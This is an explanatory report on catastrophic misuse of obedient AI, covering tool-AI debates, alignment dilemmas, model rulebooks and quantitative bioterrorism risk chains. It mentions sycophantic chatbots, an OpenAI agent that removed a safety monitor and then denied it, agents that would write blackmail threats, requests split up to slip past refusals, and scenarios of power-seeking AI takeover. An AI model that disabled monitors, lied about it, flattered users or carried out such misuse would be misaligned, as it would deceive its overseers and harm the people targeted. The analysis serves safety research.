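# Catastrophic misuse of obedient AI: the risk that remains when humans supply the goals

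## What it means for AI to be an obedient tool

Catastrophic misuse of AI is the deliberate use of AI systems to cause harm on the scale of mass death, or to destroy a society's ability to govern itself. People might use AI to make a biological weapon, disable the computers behind a power grid, fight a war or seize a government. In each case, people choose the harmful aim and the AI supplies skill and labour. Much of the literature on catastrophic AI risk is instead about AI systems that come to pursue aims nobody gave them. If AI systems only ever did what people asked, how much catastrophic risk would remain?

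*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that AGI, meaning future AI agents with general intelligence, poses catastrophic risks if it is at odds with human goals, and that AGI which serves human goals still creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. Judging the size of that remaining risk requires some care with words, because writers on the subject use "tool", "obedience" and "misuse" to mean several different things.

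### The terms

An *obedient tool* is an AI system that pursues only the aims its user or operator gives it, even if it carries out long tasks unaided. For example, if someone asks a travel assistant for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday, it compares fares, buys the ticket and stops.

*Misuse* is when a human deliberately directs an AI system to cause serious harm. An everyday example is fraud, such as when a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. When *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, impersonation on scam calls was among the most common publicly known forms of misuse.

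*Misalignment* occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A mild and familiar case is the flattering chatbot, which praises an argument if the user claims to like it and criticizes the same argument if the user claims to dislike it. Developers did not intend this behavior, but Shah and colleagues explain that the people who rated answers during training tended to reward agreement.

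An *accident* is harm that nobody intended and that the system did not aim to cause. Shah and colleagues call these cases mistakes and give the example of an AI system that took a joke for advice and suggested using glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. They distinguish accidents from misalignment by where the reason for the harm lies. If a system tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the harm is an accident because the reason lies in the system's surroundings. Flattery is misalignment because the reason lies inside the system and its training, where an investigator could in principle find it.

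A *catastrophe* is harm on the scale of mass death, or the lasting loss of a society's ability to govern itself. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people, illustrates the scale of death meant here. A coup that permanently ended a country's free elections would also qualify, even if it killed few people or none. A cyberattack that closed a local hospital for a week would be serious but far from catastrophic.

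*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with AI than with the other resources they already have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two habits of usage: researchers on human performance mean any measurable gain from access to AI, while AI safety researchers mostly care whether the gain creates or amplifies a risk. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a simple ratio,

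U = HAI / H,

where HAI is how well people perform with the AI and H is how well they perform without it. Suppose someone who has never programmed tries to build an online shop. Working from books and a search engine, they score 10 out of 100 on a checklist of features; with an AI system they score 80. Their uplift is 8. A professional who goes from 75 to 90 has an uplift of 1.2 from the same system. The choice of baseline matters as much as the AI does, and for this reason Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define an uplift study as a comparison against something relevant, such as the internet without AI.

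The ratio has drawbacks for thinking about catastrophe. It is the same whether the chance of success rises from 1 percent to 8 percent or from 10 percent to 80 percent, and it is undefined for a person who could do nothing alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also includes a second ratio, which divides HAI by the human's score alone or the AI's score alone, whichever is higher. If the AI system could have built the shop unaided and scored the same 80, this second ratio is 1, because the novice added nothing to the score. An obedient tool can therefore give enormous uplift to a user who contributes only the goal.

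### Acting only when asked, and having no aims

Calling something a "tool" suggests both that it is passive and that it has no aims of its own. A hammer stays on the bench until somebody picks it up, and it has no preference about what it hits. A route-planning app also has both properties, which makes them easy to confuse, but a system can have either without the other. A coding agent told to move a company's records to a new database isn't passive, since it may take hundreds of steps without asking anything, but it is pursuing an aim that a human set. Conversely, a flattering chatbot produces nothing until a user types, yet its answers tend towards winning the user's approval when the user wanted an honest opinion.

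It is no longer fair to describe AI as passive. Bengio and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can use tools, adapt to its surroundings and pursue goals with little or no human oversight, a definition that leaves open who chose the goals. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures this ability by the length of the tasks agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured in human working time, and the agent itself may need more or less. In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that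 take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated, so measuring stronger agents would require still longer tasks.

The premise of obedient AI should be that the user supplies the goal, not that the system sits idle between questions. An agent that spends hours on a task will adopt many intermediate goals, such as finding a password reset page or getting a test to pass. These still belong to the user's project as long as they serve the user's aim and the agent drops them when the user calls off the task.

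An "obedient" AI can mean one that does what its user literally asks or one that does what its user means. Brookings' commentary *The HAL dilemma* (2025) locates the danger in AI "doing exactly what we ask". Its cases include trading algorithms that set off a market crash while optimising for speed and profit, and a YouTube recommender that promoted misinformation because controversy kept people watching. Nobody who set those objectives wanted these results, so the cases are failures to convey an intention and belong with accidents and misalignment. When someone asks for a working nerve agent and gets one, the instruction matches the intention and the harm is what the person wanted. Isolating misuse therefore requires imagining a tool that carries out what its user means. Commercial models are not fully obedient in this sense, because they sometimes misread what users mean and they refuse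 some requests.

### Tool AI and AI services

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) is the best-known early case for building AI as a tool. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held that a future AI would pursue some fixed goal with overwhelming ability, and that researchers had to learn in advance how to make the goal "Friendly", or compatible with what humans want. Karnofsky replied that this ignored how software ordinarily works. Google Maps, for example, considers possible routes, scores each for distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route changes the settings. The program does not try to maximise anything in the world and has no reason to deceive anyone.

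Karnofsky generalised this. A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given its data, and summarises the calculation for a human, while an agent makes the same calculation and then executes the action. Programmers can usually separate calculating from executing, so he thought they could build even a very general AI as a tool, and that it would be far safer that way.

His essay has little on malicious users, though it does discuss a programmer who launches an agent to outrun rivals and gain power. Karnofsky argued that such a person would ignore any theory of Friendliness, and that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He had been much blunter a year earlier, in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took the institute's side. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a program like Google Maps into which a user could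 type a goal, such as becoming powerful, and get back directions. Karnofsky called it "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about the institute's scenario of a machine with a runaway goal. He expected that the first reckless and unethical person to switch one on would probably win, by having it design superweapons before anybody else had a comparable system. He thought the program would be safe with a well-intentioned user, particularly one willing to let other people impose checks and balances.

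Tallinn agreed that somebody might use such a program to take over the world, though he suspected they could wreck it by mistake first. He also doubted that the program would stay passive, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that kept querying the tool for the best next move and then made it. As an example, he described a loop that queries the tool for which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that adding such a program would probably be easy, but questioned whether a program that only sent data could achieve as much as a well-funded human.

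Tallinn has turned out to be right on this point. Today's agents are built in much the same way. Ordinary software calls a language model, executes the step the model proposes, reports the result back and calls the model again. Whether the system is passive depends on that software and the person who runs it. Karnofsky's worry about the user never depended on the system being passive, and it applies at least as strongly to an agent.

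Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed AI that need not be passive but still has limits. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described advanced AI as a growing range of services, each performing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a machine. One service would develop new services, so the whole could become very capable without any single system having broad aims of its own. Agents would be one product among others. Drexler saw no sharp line between agents and non-agents, and he warned that services working together might start to behave like an agent that nobody had planned.

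His long report covers bad actors in one short paragraph. He wrote that AI services are neutral in their applications and that people already use them to do intentional harm. Better services could empower such people further, in ways both expected and not yet imagined, but could also help others detect them and defend against them. He left the remedies to future policy research. Elsewhere he wrote that a particularly difficult prospect was humans deliberately building agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. Neither he nor Karnofsky thought that removing an AI system's own aims would make it safe, though neither examined human misuse in much depth.

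### Who can be a misuser

The size of the remaining risk also depends on whose actions count as misuse. Shah and colleagues sort the dangers of AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and define misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". This definition suits their purpose because they group risks by the remedies each calls for, and in a company's plan for its own models, the company is the defender and a hostile user is the adversary.

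The definition works less well when the developer is the one doing harm. If a security ministry trains a model to find and track dissidents, the harm matches the developer's intent. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent, so the ministry's project is neither. Nobody has made a mistake, and the harm is not structural, because they define structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends. The project therefore fits none of their four areas. Neither does an army's use of a model for an unlawful attack with its maker's full consent.

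Shah and colleagues state that their four areas are not exhaustive, and they recognise part of the danger. They observe that automation makes a bad actor less dependent on other people's help. They also list AI surveillance that stabilises a dictatorship among the structural risks, which their plan does not cover. This classification is a problem because a lasting dictatorship may be someone's goal.

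Shah and colleagues quote a wider definition of "malicious use" from 2018, by Miles Brundage and others, which covers any individual or organisation that deploys AI to undermine the security of another. Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally. Neither definition exempts the developer. From here on, this report uses "misuse" in this wider sense, so the human who directs the harm may be a user, a developer or a government, with or without the approval of whoever made the system. One drawback is that the wider sense includes cases, especially in war, where people will disagree about whether a deliberate harm was justified. It also makes the line between misuse and misalignment somewhat less clear, since a model can obey its developer while working against its users.

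Three kinds of actor matter for what follows, and they differ in what they lack.

*Individuals and small groups* include lone attackers, criminal gangs and terrorist cells. They have little money and few experts, and they depend on models built by others. Because they start from a low baseline, AI can greatly increase what they are able to do. They are also numerous, and Shah and colleagues warn that AI could greatly increase the number of people able to cause severe harm.

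*States* already employ weapons scientists, hackers and soldiers. The uplift ratio may be modest for them on any single task, but they stand to gain speed, scale and lower cost. They can buy models, requisition them or train their own, and they write the laws that would restrict everyone else.

*Insiders who control AI systems* include an AI company's executives, the engineers who can access a model's weights (its trained parameters) and the officials in charge of a government's systems. The filters a company applies to its customers do little against people with the authority to switch them off. Shah and colleagues recommend limiting how many people can access the weights on their own. This offers some protection against a rogue employee, but much less against the leaders who set the limit.

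The same person can belong to more than one of these groups. A president who uses a national AI system against foreign enemies is acting for a state, but if they use it to stay in office after losing an election, they are an insider taking power from the society that gave them control of it.

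## Why more obedient AI can be easier to misuse

A politician who wants to use AI to stay in office after losing an election needs a system that reliably does what it is told. A system with its own aims might abandon the plan halfway or use it for another purpose. Progress in making AI obedient therefore helps this politician as well as everyone else. The philosopher Simon Friederich based an argument on this point in 2023.

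### Friederich's argument

Friederich used "aligned" in a narrow sense that is common among AI researchers, in which an aligned system always tries to do what its operators want. The argument has four steps:

1. A fully aligned AI tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is.
2. An AI far more capable than any human gives great power to whoever directs it.
3. Sooner or later, some operators will want terrible things.
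4. Success at alignment therefore ends up giving great power to people who will use it terribly.

Friederich was concerned about military conquest, dictatorships that nobody could overthrow, and rulers who hand so much authority to an AI that they lose control of it. He thought researchers could largely end the danger from misaligned AI by learning how to align it, but that aligned AI would be open to abuse for as long as it existed.

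The first step is true by definition only for AI that defers completely to its operators. GPT-4 did not defer completely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that it resisted giving harmful answers even when its own designers asked for them.

The second step assumes an AI that is far better than people at almost everything. A system that is better at only some tasks helps its operator only with those tasks, which is much less than power over everyone else. Rivals with equally capable systems might also hold each other back. Friederich doubted that this balance would be stable. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while an AI attack could be covert and deniable. Foreign rivals also do little to protect people from a dictator in their own country. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that if many people have such an AI, any one of them could try to subjugate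 the rest.

The third step is easy to accept for a product with millions of users and harder for a small, carefully chosen group. Friederich's answer was that power changes people and new operators eventually replace the old ones, so any good luck in who controls the AI would almost surely end. How likely a catastrophe is depends on how the risk changes over time. If each year brings a 1 percent chance that someone with control of such an AI causes a catastrophe, the chance of at least one over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. But if institutions managed to halve that yearly risk every year, the total would never reach 2 percent. Friederich's argument therefore requires a yearly risk that doesn't shrink quickly, and he gave a reason to expect one. An AI that obeys a president won't resist when the president breaks the rules on its use, and the people who should enforce those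 rules then face a president strengthened by AI.

His remedy was to build AI that serves no particular operator and resists capture by powerful individuals, much as a good university or constitutional court does. He called such AI "unaligned". Others would call it aligned with society as a whole, so part of the disagreement is about whose aims an AI should serve.

### The dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare Friederich's worry with the more familiar one that misaligned AGI may take power from humanity. They call the choice between these dangers the AGI alignment dilemma, and they assess both, starting with misalignment.

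The first half rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so an AI with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that extreme power may serve a goal no better than moderate power, and that seizing it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for a vastly superior system. They add that some goals, such as maximising pleasure, have no limit in time or space, so more power would always help. A second objection is that AGI may act on a collection of habits, each triggered by particular situations, instead of consistently pursuing one goal. They reply that such a system could still plan, and that its habits might include seeking power. They consider the argument credible but not established.

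For a perfectly obedient tool, only the second half of the dilemma matters. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it can't be settled by definition alone, simply by saying that an AI that does what people want will do bad things for bad people.

### Whose aims the AI serves

They define alignment as a match between an AI's goals and those of some group A, the *alignment target*. A might be one user, a company or all of humanity. The AI gives no weight to anyone outside A, so A's members can use it to harm outsiders without limit. Friederich's argument works well when A is small. But if A contains every *moral patient*, meaning every being whose interests count morally, there are no outsiders to ignore, and misuse no longer follows from the meaning of "aligned".

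This reply is correct but less comforting than it sounds, because the members of such a large group want incompatible things. An AI that serves all of them needs some way to weigh their interests, and whoever chooses that method might choose it badly or selfishly.

The choice of target matters even for a single request. A campaign manager whose candidate is about to lose a close election might ask an AI agent to find election officials with debts or embarrassing secrets, then threaten to expose each one unless they falsify the count.

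If the agent is aligned to the manager, it searches the records, writes the threats and sends them. The better it understands what the manager means, the more effective the threats will be.

If the agent is aligned to its developer's rules, the result depends on those rules. Most companies would want it to refuse. A developer working for the ruling party could add an exception for the party, and the agent would then comply. The manager might also divide the work into requests that could each pass the rules even though the whole task would break them, asking first for a list of officials with court judgments against them and later for help with a firm letter.

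An agent aligned to everyone affected must consider the officials and the voters too, so it refuses. It may also have reason to warn the officials. Few people would want an assistant that reports them on its own judgement, and its mistakes could do considerable harm. It might also refuse lawful requests, such as one for a harsh but accurate advertisement about the other candidate.

Alignment also comes in degrees. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think partial alignment might be enough to prevent an AI takeover without making catastrophic misuse likely. But it could also make catastrophic misuse likely without preventing a takeover. An agent that follows instructions reliably for one afternoon could send threats, even if nobody could trust it to help run a country for years.

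They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A *statically* aligned system has goals that match its target's current goals and keeps them even if the target's goals change, while a *dynamically* aligned system updates its goals to match. Suppose the campaign manager began honestly and turned to threats only when the polls went bad. The static agent would still be trying to win votes by persuasion, while the dynamic agent would have moved on to blackmail. Long, adaptable plans for misuse need dynamic alignment. But a static agent also keeps its old goals when its user changes for the better or discovers that the original goal was a mistake, and it is then misaligned.

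Safety researchers often want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that whoever can correct a system can also repurpose it. They add that a superhuman agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed in most cases, but a system with little agency cannot resist. Making AI more like a passive tool may therefore lower the risk from misalignment but raise the risk from misuse.

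### What present training methods do

Whether alignment work increases misuse in practice is an empirical question, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine the methods developers use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers people prefer. Constitutional AI is similar, except that a language model gives the feedback. Representation engineering changes the model's internal activity directly, for example to make it more honest.

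Developers typically use the first two methods to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. A more helpful and honest model is also a better source of dangerous information. Training for harmlessness is meant to reduce this risk, but the three aims can conflict, and people trying to get past a model's refusals often exploit the conflict.

The methods also work for almost any goal. Someone with enough access to a harmless model can use them to make it harmful, sometimes with very little extra training. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) acknowledges that its method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Aligning a model to serve everybody is therefore less reassuring, because the model can be retrained to serve a few.

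Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment methods probably increase the chance of catastrophic misuse, though they call the matter speculative. They describe how this could happen but don't measure how much risk any method adds. Much of the added risk comes with making any technology more useful, since a model that follows no instructions is as poor an assistant for a doctor as for a terrorist. The paper also leaves open whether present methods produce static or dynamic alignment. Training a model to follow arbitrary instructions seems to produce dynamic alignment, while training it towards a fixed set of preferences seems to produce static alignment.

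They do not reject alignment, but they suggest more work on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs. That could make refusals harder to bypass without giving anyone finer control over the model's goals. They also favour measures such as outside risk assessments before release, which could reduce both dangers.

### Refusal is an alignment task

An agent that refuses to threaten the officials serves the aims of whoever decided it should refuse, so it is no longer purely obedient to its user. To build such an agent, developers have to make it refuse reliably when a user argues, lies about the purpose or breaks the job into innocent-looking pieces, including in situations that nobody anticipated during training. They also have to keep it from refusing a journalist who wants to understand how criminals blackmail officials. Much of alignment research is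 about getting models to act as their developers intended in unfamiliar situations.

Anyone who assumes that AI simply does what users want can't also rely on it to refuse harmful requests. A company could keep the model obedient and block dangerous requests with separate filters, but it would still have to train those filters to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones in the way it intended.

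Firm refusals also carry a risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a model that resists changes to its goals may be harder to misuse, but researchers have long treated the same tendency as a risk factor for AI takeover. If the goals were wrong, people would struggle to change them. Developers therefore need a model that resists some people but lets others change its goals.

### The rules for GPT and Claude

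OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a rulebook for its AI called the Model Spec, which it rewrote in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and OpenAI keeps firm limits only where people need protection.

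In the previous year's version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave the highest authority to "root" rules, which come only from the Spec itself and which no one can override in a conversation. Below them came system rules from OpenAI, then instructions from developers, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found this order fundamentally unchanged in the rewrite.

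He also found no change in OpenAI's "red lines", its commitments about what it will never allow people to do with its models. These cover the creation of biological, nuclear and cyber weapons, as well as mass surveillance, manipulation and the erosion of participation in civic processes. The campaign manager's request would very likely cross them. For most other requests, the 2025 version describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool" for empowering users and developers. In it, OpenAI also acknowledges that when instructions are harmful, empowering the user directly conflicts with preventing harm. Its solution was to have the model obey unless a request falls into a category that requires it to refuse or give a safer answer.

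OpenAI has deliberately avoided the widest alignment target. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want models to pursue this goal autonomously. If models chose which orders to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions very broadly. In one of the document's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI wants the model to write it without first demanding an ethical justification. A model aligned to everyone affected would have to consider the future smokers.

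The October version of the Spec adds a section on human control, which Mowshowitz summarises as requiring the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown. Users therefore cannot change the model's limits, while OpenAI can rewrite them and retrain the model to match. Like a company's filters, the Spec does little to restrain OpenAI's own leaders unless something outside the company, such as a legal duty built into the AI, also binds them.

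Anthropic has written a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. In theory, a model with good character would refuse to blackmail officials because blackmail is wrong, and might recognise the plan even when the manager divides it into steps that no rule forbids. But such judgement is harder to predict than a list of prohibitions, and it depends heavily on whether training instilled the intended character.

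Rules also depend on training. Constantin reported that OpenAI admitted its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A week before publishing the new version of the Spec, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

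## How a harmful aim becomes a catastrophe

An AI system may answer a harmful request because its rules allow it or its training fails to prevent it. To cause a catastrophe, the person must still turn the answer into a workable plan, obtain materials, make a weapon, use it against many people and avoid arrest in the meantime. Most people who try will fail at one of these steps. How much danger AI adds depends on which steps it makes easier and how hard the others remain.

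### The risk chain

Analysts estimate this danger by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of getting through every step:

expected successful attacks per year = willing actors × attempts per actor per year × (planning × materials × production × delivery × escaping detection)

Each term in the brackets is a success rate between 0 and 1. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the same factors for cyberattacks, then multiplies by the damage from each successful attack to get expected harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a general procedure in which modellers first estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then ask experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model with particular test scores. Finally, they use a computer to draw many random values from the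 experts' ranges, which shows how uncertain the total is.

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that 50 actors each make two attempts a year and each of the five steps succeeds 30 percent of the time. The expected number of successes is 100 × 0.3^5, or 0.24 a year, about one every four years. Now suppose AI raises the success rate to 90 percent for planning and escaping detection, the two steps that depend most on information. The expected number rises to 100 × 0.9^2 × 0.3^3, or 2.2 a year.

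But if the other three steps succeed only 5 percent of the time, the same help raises the figure from 0.001 to 0.01. That is still a ninefold gain, but the rate goes from one success in about 900 years to one in about 100.

The three hard steps are bottlenecks. Once AI has raised the information steps to 0.9, making them perfect would raise the overall chance of success by less than a quarter, while raising one hard step from 0.05 to 0.5 would multiply it by ten. A model's expert answers about planning are therefore weak evidence about the overall risk without an estimate of how hard the remaining steps are. The risk also depends on the size of the harm. If each success killed a million people, an increase from 0.001 to 0.01 expected successes a year would raise expected deaths from about 1,000 a year to about 10,000.

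*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to biological weapons and finds that AI gives large gains in planning but low and uncertain gains over the whole chain. The paper treats the bottlenecks as real but temporary protection, because better design software and automated laboratories could turn some physical problems into information problems.

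### Where simple multiplication fails

Multiplying average success rates gives the right answer only if success at each step is independent of success at the others. But a group that manages one difficult step is probably competent, and so will do better at the rest. Suppose that 10 of the 100 attempts come from skilled groups with a 90 percent success rate at every step, and the other 90 come from groups with a rate of about 23 percent. The average rate is still 30 percent, but the expected number of successes rises from 0.24 to about 6 a year, and the skilled groups account for nearly all of them.

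Modellers can correct for this by estimating the odds of completing each step only for people who got through the previous ones. For example, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) gives attackers who have already succeeded in the laboratory better odds against real-world obstacles than he would give the average novice.

Alternative routes also raise the total risk. If an actor has three independent ways through a step, each with a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14 percent. Anterola and colleagues point out that treating such a step as a single obstacle understates the risk.

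Even a well-built chain depends on the accuracy of its numbers. Cyber modellers can check their estimates against breach reports and simulated attacks, but biological modellers have almost no successful sophisticated attacks to learn from, so their estimates of attackers' success rates rest on organised expert opinion. The formula also suits attacks by many separate actors better than it suits a coup, where a few people depend on how soldiers, judges and officials respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against using the same multiplication for every route to disaster and calls for separate evidence for each link, including the link from serious harm to permanent harm.

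### What AI can change

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* divides the effects of AI into three kinds: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, more attacks, and the ability to hit more valuable or better-defended targets. These correspond to different parts of the formula, and an obedient tool could affect all of them.

AI's most familiar effect is on skill. It can explain a task, find mistakes or do the work itself, which raises the success rate at one or more steps.

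AI can also replace helpers. Someone who recruits a programmer or a scientist risks choosing a person who refuses or calls the police. Working with an AI system removes that risk, so more people can make an attempt and fewer of them get caught. But acting alone doesn't guarantee secrecy. In the studies Righetti collected, between 21 and 76 percent of lone attackers leaked something about their plans, depending on what the researchers counted as a leak.

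More people can attempt such a project when it takes less money and time, and time may matter more than it seems. Righetti estimated from past plots and other evidence that, of the people who put a month into one, about a third would continue for three months and only 8 percent for a year. An AI system that shortened a year's work to three months would therefore help many people who would otherwise have given up, while a system useful only to those willing to work for a year would help very few.

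If success looks more likely, more people may attempt an attack. Righetti's main AI scenario assumes that science graduates become twice as likely to do so. AI might also increase the harm from each success, such as by helping an attacker reach a larger target. These effects multiply, so doubling the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the overall success rate and the harm per success would make expected harm 16 times as large.

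### Strong actors and numerous actors

The number of steps also affects who is most dangerous. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modelled this for biological risks in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). They assumed that a few actors are very powerful while most are weak, and that more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step. They found that if an event happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

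In a simplified example, one strong actor succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, and 1,000 weak actors each succeed 10 percent of the time. If an attempt requires five successful steps, the expected number of successful attempts is 0.59 for the strong actor and 0.01 for all the weak actors combined. If it requires two, the numbers are 0.81 and 10. An AI system that reliably performs three of the five steps for anyone who asks would have nearly the same effect as cutting the number of steps from five to two.

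Righetti estimated the risk at the weak end of this range, from individuals and groups of up to five people trying to cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. His model multiplies the number of people with enough money and education by their success rates in the laboratory and in the field, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an epidemic follows and the deaths it would cause. He put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 percent a year without further help from AI. If AI enabled another 10 percent of science graduates to do the laboratory work and also helped with planning, he estimated that the chance would rise to about 1 percent a year and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000.

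In this scenario the number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold, because Righetti thinks the newly capable people are less likely than trained biologists to want an attack. His ranges are wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the AI help and from 0.15 to 13 percent with it. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower central estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

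All of this concerns only one kind of attacker. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article by Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which argues that the field has focused too much on the lone terrorist with a virus. They think this leaves states and organised terrorist groups dangerously under-examined. Sandberg and Nelson's result supports their view as long as the chain of steps needed for an attack stays long.

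### Aum Shinrikyo

A group can have money, scientists and murderous intent and still fail to cause a catastrophe. The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in the 1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that an apocalypse was inevitable, and eventually that the sect should hasten it. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology.

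In 1990 and 1993 the sect released what it hoped were biological weapons at several places in and around Tokyo. Apparently nobody fell ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. But its attacks with sarin, a chemical nerve agent, killed seven people in the town of Matsumoto in 1994, and killed 13 and injured more than 5,500 on the Tokyo underground in 1995, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016).

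*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) gives the most detailed account of the weapons programmes, drawing on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the project, attributed the difference between the chemical and biological programmes to the kind of knowledge each weapon required. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes hands-on skill. Researchers call this *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire through practice and struggle to write down.

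Bleek thinks the sect's biological programme probably never obtained a dangerous organism, and that if it had, the sect would probably have struggled to grow and spread it. This fits the picture of a chain with several bottlenecks, but the failures also had a common cause in the sect's carelessness and impatience. Bleek attributes the programme's failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be more competent. A patient expert adviser might have corrected several of the sect's mistakes, although it could not have made Asahara's followers take its advice.

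The sect's persistence is also worrying. It tried biological weapons again after failing with them, and turned to chemical weapons when the biological ones kept failing. A model of any single weapon doesn't account for such switching. The police could have noticed earlier, since they took samples after neighbours complained of a foul smell, but nobody tested the samples until after the 1995 attack.

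### How rare is the intent?

In the years after Aum's attacks, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) examined these predictions about 25 years after the sect was active, when the deadlines had passed without such an attack.

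Part of the explanation is that very few people seem to want one. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by non-state actors to obtain such weapons, of which 263 succeeded, but obtaining a weapon falls far short of killing thousands of people with it. He estimates that each year about 0.3 per million biologists with laboratory doctorates put at least a month of work into an epidemic weapon, compared with 0.03 per million science graduates and 0.01 per million other people. The US homicide rate, at 5 to 8 a year per 100,000 people, is more than a thousand times his figure for science graduates.

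There are reasons to expect such low numbers. Most terrorists want attention or political change, and a contagious disease could kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State had their scientists work on weapons that do not spread from person to person. These reasons apply less to a doomsday sect, or to someone who acts alone and feels no loyalty to anybody.

Nobody knows the true rates of harmful intent well. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year had such intentions. The forecasters he surveyed gave rates for science graduates ranging from about 0.01 to 100 per million. Intent also rises and falls over time, as when jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 during the 2010s. A well-known successful attack could inspire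 imitators, so the past rate may be a poor guide to the rate after a first catastrophe.

Another approach extrapolates from the size of past attacks. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) uses earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism, in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If this pattern held at every scale, the rarest and largest attacks would account for most of the expected deaths. The paper extends the pattern to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people and estimates that about 14 in every million attacks would be that deadly. This is a very long extrapolation, since the paper's example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is Aum Shinrikyo's, and nearly all of those casualties survived.

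### The vulnerable world hypothesis

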